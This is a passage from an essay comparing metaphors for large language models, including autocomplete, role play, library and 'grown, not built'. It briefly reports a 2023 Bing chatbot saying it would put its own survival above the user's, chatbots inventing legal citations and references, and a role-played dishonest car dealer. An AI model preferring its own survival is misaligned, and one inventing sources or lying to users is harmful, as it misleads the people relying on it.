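In Lin's reading, this warning sets language against science and encourages people to see an LLM as merely a text generator. It treats the training task as if that determined the reliability of every system built on an LLM. Suppose one researcher asks a chatbot without a search tool for references and pastes them into a paper, while another uses a system that searches a journal database and reads every article it finds. The second researcher's references are much more likely to be sound, but the warning doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

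Lin would instead ask which instructions, settings and tools produced the text, and how someone checked it against primary sources. A journal could therefore require authors to name the system, state whether it searched current literature, and open every source they cite.

In the APS's defense, it wrote "can", and chatbots do sometimes invent convincing references. Lin's analysis is one author's reading of a few sentences, and it doesn't measure whether they caused harm, such as worse decisions by editors. Lin also cites a study in which about 70% of journals had AI policies, but rates of AI-assisted writing were similar at journals with and without them. If the policies hardly affected what authors did, flaws in their wording may not have mattered much.

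Lin has a similar objection to a statement by SAGE and the APS that AI cannot replicate "human creative and critical thinking", because the statement puts a strong claim about minds into a publishing rule. But Lin's own model of LLMs includes the claim that they lack human-like understanding and consciousness, even though Lin concludes that the framework doesn't settle whether they genuinely understand.

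### Giving a system too much credit

Institutions have also made the opposite error of treating a program as if it were a person. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about false information from the airline's chatbot, the airline suggested that the chatbot could be responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable. However, Air Canada had a financial reason to make this argument and may not have believed it.

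In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers gave a US court citations to cases that ChatGPT had invented. One explained that he had thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine. He trusted it too much because he pictured a database rather than a mind. Many Americans picture chatbots the same way. Lin notes that some courts responded with orders about "AI use" in general, although the specific danger was fabricated sources.

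There is less evidence that human-like descriptions of AI themselves mislead institutions. Lin cites an analysis that found such descriptions in UNESCO's guidance on generative AI for education and research, but this does not show that the wording led to a bad decision.

Experts have overestimated AI even when it did not use human-like language. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, an article for the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) reports that Hinton has admitted his forecast was wrong. He had based it on how well AI could read scans, which is only part of a radiologist's job.

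AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists Hinton's forecast among four misses out of five settled predictions. The anonymous site picks the "loudest" predictions, so this is not a fair sample of expert opinion. It also lists as a miss Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. That phrase describes software as if it were an employee, which makes the forecast hard to grade, because an agent can do much of a programmer's work without being hired.

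## Is there a better comparison?

A better comparison than "autocomplete" or "parrot" would give people more accurate expectations of chatbots. Writers have proposed several replacements, and we can test each by asking what a user who believed it would expect a chatbot to do. None has caught on so far. Making Science Public's *Metaphors in AI and genomics* notes that newer labels such as "context machines" and "cultural technologies" have not seriously challenged the parrot.

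### A role player without a script

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests treating a chatbot as if it were playing a character. People can then say that the character believes something without saying that the network does. The paper was trying to avoid both words such as "knows" and "thinks", which exaggerate how much a chatbot resembles a person, and strictly technical substitutes, which are hard to read. Some critics prefer technical terms anyway, including Bender and Inie (2026). In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, they write that AI does not make "mistakes" or actually answer questions, and they speak of "probabilistic automation systems" instead.

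The idea comes from one way of turning a base model into a chatbot. Before the user's first message, developers put a hidden introduction that describes a helpful assistant and often includes sample dialogue. A model that continues text well will then write what such an assistant would say. If the conversation turns into a story about a threatened machine, the model is likely to write what threatened machines say in science fiction. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over the user's.

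Shanahan and colleagues prefer to compare a chatbot to an improviser, because an actor in a scripted play knows the part in advance. More precisely, they describe the model as a simulator, an idea they take from Janus. Many characters fit the conversation so far, and each reply rules some of them out.

Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot that agrees to "think of an object" need not choose one, and only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers.

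How often this happens depends on the probabilities. Suppose five objects fit all the answers, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The chance that two attempts name different objects is

1 − (0.5² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.68

For a player who had settled on an object, the chance of a different answer would be 0. It would also be close to 0 for a chatbot at a very low temperature, so getting the same answer twice doesn't prove that the chatbot had chosen in advance.

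The role-play comparison therefore correctly suggests that a chatbot, when asked what it was "thinking", may make up an answer on the spot. Claude did something similar when it said it had carried the 1. Shanahan and colleagues note an exception for a chatbot that records its chosen object in a hidden monologue. Today's reasoning models can do this if the product keeps that note in the context.

The same picture suggests a rough way to tell why a model has made a false statement. Regenerating the answer several times should produce very different answers if the model is inventing them, but the same mistake if its information is outdated. A model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might keep naming France as champions. A model playing a dishonest car dealer would change its lies to suit the buyer, so an investigator could catch it by posing as two buyers who know different things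 about the car. The check can fail because a model that gives one invented date a probability of 0.9 will usually repeat it.

The role-play comparison is a poor guide to what a chatbot can do. An actor who plays a surgeon can't operate, so people who hear "role-play" may think a chatbot's skills are pretended too. But Claude really ran GPT-2 for Kelsey Piper, and in 2026 models solved important open problems in mathematics. Shanahan and colleagues recognised part of this difficulty when they wrote that once a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, it matters less whether it is only playing a role.

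They also wrote mainly about base models, and said it was unclear how reinforcement learning affected their account. Reinforcement learning favours whatever output scores well, even if no character in the training text would have written it.

### A library or a market

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare LLMs to the things people use to draw on what others know, and think it is a mistake to start from intelligent agents. Libraries and print give people access to information, while markets and bureaucracies condense it. A price, for example, lets a buyer act without knowing how anyone made the product.

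These summaries all lose something. A price may leave out the harm from carbon emissions. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks focused on a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market. Farrell and colleagues see LLMs as similar summaries of human writing, and use Chiang's JPEG analogy to describe what gets lost. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants, as well as with the people who rated the model's answers during training.

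This comparison leads users to expect good answers on common subjects and worse ones on rare subjects, because developers train models to do well on average. Suppose 99% of questions are common and 1% are rare. A model that gets 95% of the common ones and 20% of the rare ones right scores 94.3% overall. A model that gets 94% of the common ones and 90% of the rare ones right scores 94.0%. Training for the average would favour the first model, although the second is far safer for anyone with a rare question. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) adds that a model may give no sign that a subject is unfamiliar to it.

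The cipher tests by McCoy and colleagues, in which models did better on likely sentences than on unlikely ones, support this expectation.

The comparison works less well for new results and for tasks that take many steps. Shalizi (2025) calls LLMs "a new form of information retrieval", and Farrell and colleagues write that they are no more intelligent agents than library card catalogues were. A catalogue helps people find what others have already written, but nobody had written down the proofs that models produced in 2026. Models can also repair a program, run it and try again, which a catalogue can't do.

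Farrell and colleagues claimed only that scaling up existing designs would not turn LLMs into agents, and developers have since relied heavily on reinforcement learning and tools as well. Farrell and colleagues also expect an intelligent agent to form new goals of its own, and repairing a program on request doesn't show that. Even so, a user who took the library comparison literally would be unprepared for what current systems do. The comparison is more useful for questions about society, such as whether AI will make culture more uniform or how to divide a chatbot's income between its owner and the writers it learned from.

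### Grown, not built

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, likes to say that AI systems are grown more than they are built. Martin Wattenberg makes the same point with his tomato plant comparison. Growth is a good comparison for the weights because nobody designs them.

The comparison correctly leads people to expect that developers will have to find out what they have made. For example, researchers discovered after training that Claude tracks its position in a line of text along a twisting curve, which nobody at Anthropic had planned. Farrell and Shalizi, who favour a different comparison, agree that much of what happens inside these models remains obscure, and that getting them to work well is more like alchemy than a reproducible technique.

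Calling a model "grown" is misleading if it suggests that developers have only as much control as a gardener, and it can make a company's decisions seem like natural events. A gardener can't repeat a season under different conditions, but developers can go back to a checkpoint and train the model differently, as the Allen Institute for AI did with Olmo 3. They can also copy a model exactly or change a single weight. A tomato seed already contains the plant's genes, while a network starts from random weights and learns about language from the text and rewards that developers select.

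The comparison to growing something also doesn't help anyone estimate what a model can do, because it applies equally to microgpt, with its few thousand weights, and Kimi K3, with its trillions.

### The case against any single comparison

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued on the blog Windows on Theory in 2023 that modern AI is fundamentally new and that no single metaphor captures all its essential features. One of his examples is the word "computer", which originally meant a person who did calculations. NASA still employed such people into the 1960s. Machines took over the job and the name, but calculations of that kind are now a small part of what people use computers for. Someone who thought of the machine only as a replacement for human computers would have predicted the lost jobs but not most of its later uses.

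Barak also used figures from two versions of GPT-3 to criticise the parrot comparison. The version with 13 billion weights had a loss of 1.97, and the one with 175 billion had a loss of 1.73. Since the loss is −log *p*, these correspond to typical probabilities for the correct token of

exp(−1.97) = 14% and exp(−1.73) = 17.7%

The larger model was therefore only slightly better at parroting text, yet it got 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right, compared with 9.2% for the smaller one. Part of the jump probably comes from giving credit only for complete answers. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, accuracy per digit would have risen from about 45% to 98%. That is still a much larger improvement than one would expect from the small change in loss.

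Barak was equally critical of comparisons he likes. He thinks human learning is a better model for training than statistics. But that comparison implies that networks should benefit greatly from starting with easy material, and he had not seen a convincing demonstration of this. He also questioned the comparison of AI to a new species with a bigger brain, because it implies that AI will overtake people at everything at the same time. Ability consists of many separate skills, and even mathematicians can't be put in a single order from best to worst.

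Barak also criticized an earlier version of Farrell and Shalizi's comparison with markets and bureaucracies. He found it interesting but pointed out that people were using ChatGPT as a tutor and coding assistant, which has little in common with setting prices or making decisions for a whole society.

Barak suggests that people keep using metaphors but say which aspect of AI each one describes, or which type of system and use it applies to. Lin later made a similar request, asking people to separate the training task from the deployed system. Shanahan and colleagues also recommend moving between several metaphors. The risk is that someone with several comparisons can always find one that fits after the event. To learn anything from a comparison, people need to say beforehand what it leads them to expect.

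### What a Cambridge project produced

In April 2024 a University of Cambridge fund gave seed money to a project to develop new analogies for LLMs, for experts as well as the public. Its five members were the computer scientist Ann Copestake, the writer and translator Lucy Duggan, the computational semanticist Aurelie Herbelot, the historian Amira Moeding and the philosopher Eva von Redecker (Durkin, 2024). According to the abstract of their poster, *Exploring novel figurative language to conceptualise Large Language Models* (December 2025), they began the project because existing descriptions seemed inadequate. Some commentators spoke of "reasoning" and "intelligence", while others used "autocomplete" and "pattern-matching", which imply very limited abilities.

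A 2024 paper from the group describes LLMs as "supersloppers". In a later talk, Copestake (2025) defined slop as text that has little or no value to its reader, or is so long-winded that the value is hard to find. People produced slop long before chatbots, for example in needlessly obscure legal agreements and in academic journals that publish almost anything for a fee. A superslopper is a tool for creating and delivering more slop.

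The word prepares people for a lot of text that isn't worth reading, and reminds them that institutions were already producing it. However, it describes only one use of LLMs. A user can also ask the same system to turn an obscure legal agreement into two plain paragraphs. The word also doesn't help a reader judge whether a particular answer is correct.

In a second talk in March, *Exploring figurative language to improve public understanding of LLM-based systems* (2025), Copestake asked whether some human-like descriptions might be useful after all. At both talks, she invited the audience to suggest metaphors that had helped or misled them.

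By December 2025 the group had concluded that descriptions of LLMs were no better than when it started, despite how much had been written about them. It suggested that the history of natural language processing, the field behind translation and speech recognition software, might provide a better framework than the language of AI. This could remind people that a language model is often one component of a larger system. But it could also lead them to underestimate LLMs, because few people would expect language-processing software to prove theorems. The project's abstracts don't report any test of whether its ideas improve people's understanding.

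### The comparison in reverse

People can also apply these comparisons to themselves. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) defines the term as "the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model". He suggests this belief could spread when people notice that LLMs write like humans and infer that humans think like LLMs. It could also spread when people describe their own minds with terms such as "prompting" and "next-token prediction", as earlier generations did with terms from hydraulics and computing.

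Capraro worries that employers who see workers as producers of text will find them easier to replace. Doctors might also give too much weight to what patients say and too little to how they look. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that people who treat machines as human may come to think of humans as machines.

Nobody has measured this proposed bias yet. Capraro says there is no direct evidence of how common it is or what effects it has, and that some of the risks may prove negligible. He isn't sure whether people who know more about LLMs would be more or less prone to it. Measuring it will be difficult because some comparisons between people and LLMs are reasonable. Capraro accepts, for instance, that people predict upcoming words. A questionnaire would have to distinguish that belief from the much stronger claim that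 human thought is only prediction.

### Choosing a comparison for a purpose

*Artificial Intelligence and other Speculative Metaphors* (Blythe, Lindley and Murray-Rust, 2025) discusses metaphors designed to explain, to persuade and to speculate. A comparison that suits one purpose can fail at another. The role player is probably the best comparison for understanding what a chatbot says about itself, and the library or market for understanding its effects on society. Other comparisons are more useful for the four purposes below.

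| Purpose | Comparison that serves best | What it gets across | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining training | Autocomplete | In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token | It leaves out training on rewards and what the weights learn |
| Warning of errors | Blurry JPEG | Invented details can look as sharp as real ones | It suggests that every answer is a worse copy of an existing page |
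| Predicting capability | Paper plane beside an airliner | Short code is no guide to what a large model can do | It gives no forecast for any particular task, so people still have to test the model |
| Judging risk | Grown, not built | Developers may not know what training has produced | It makes developers' choices sound like acts of nature |
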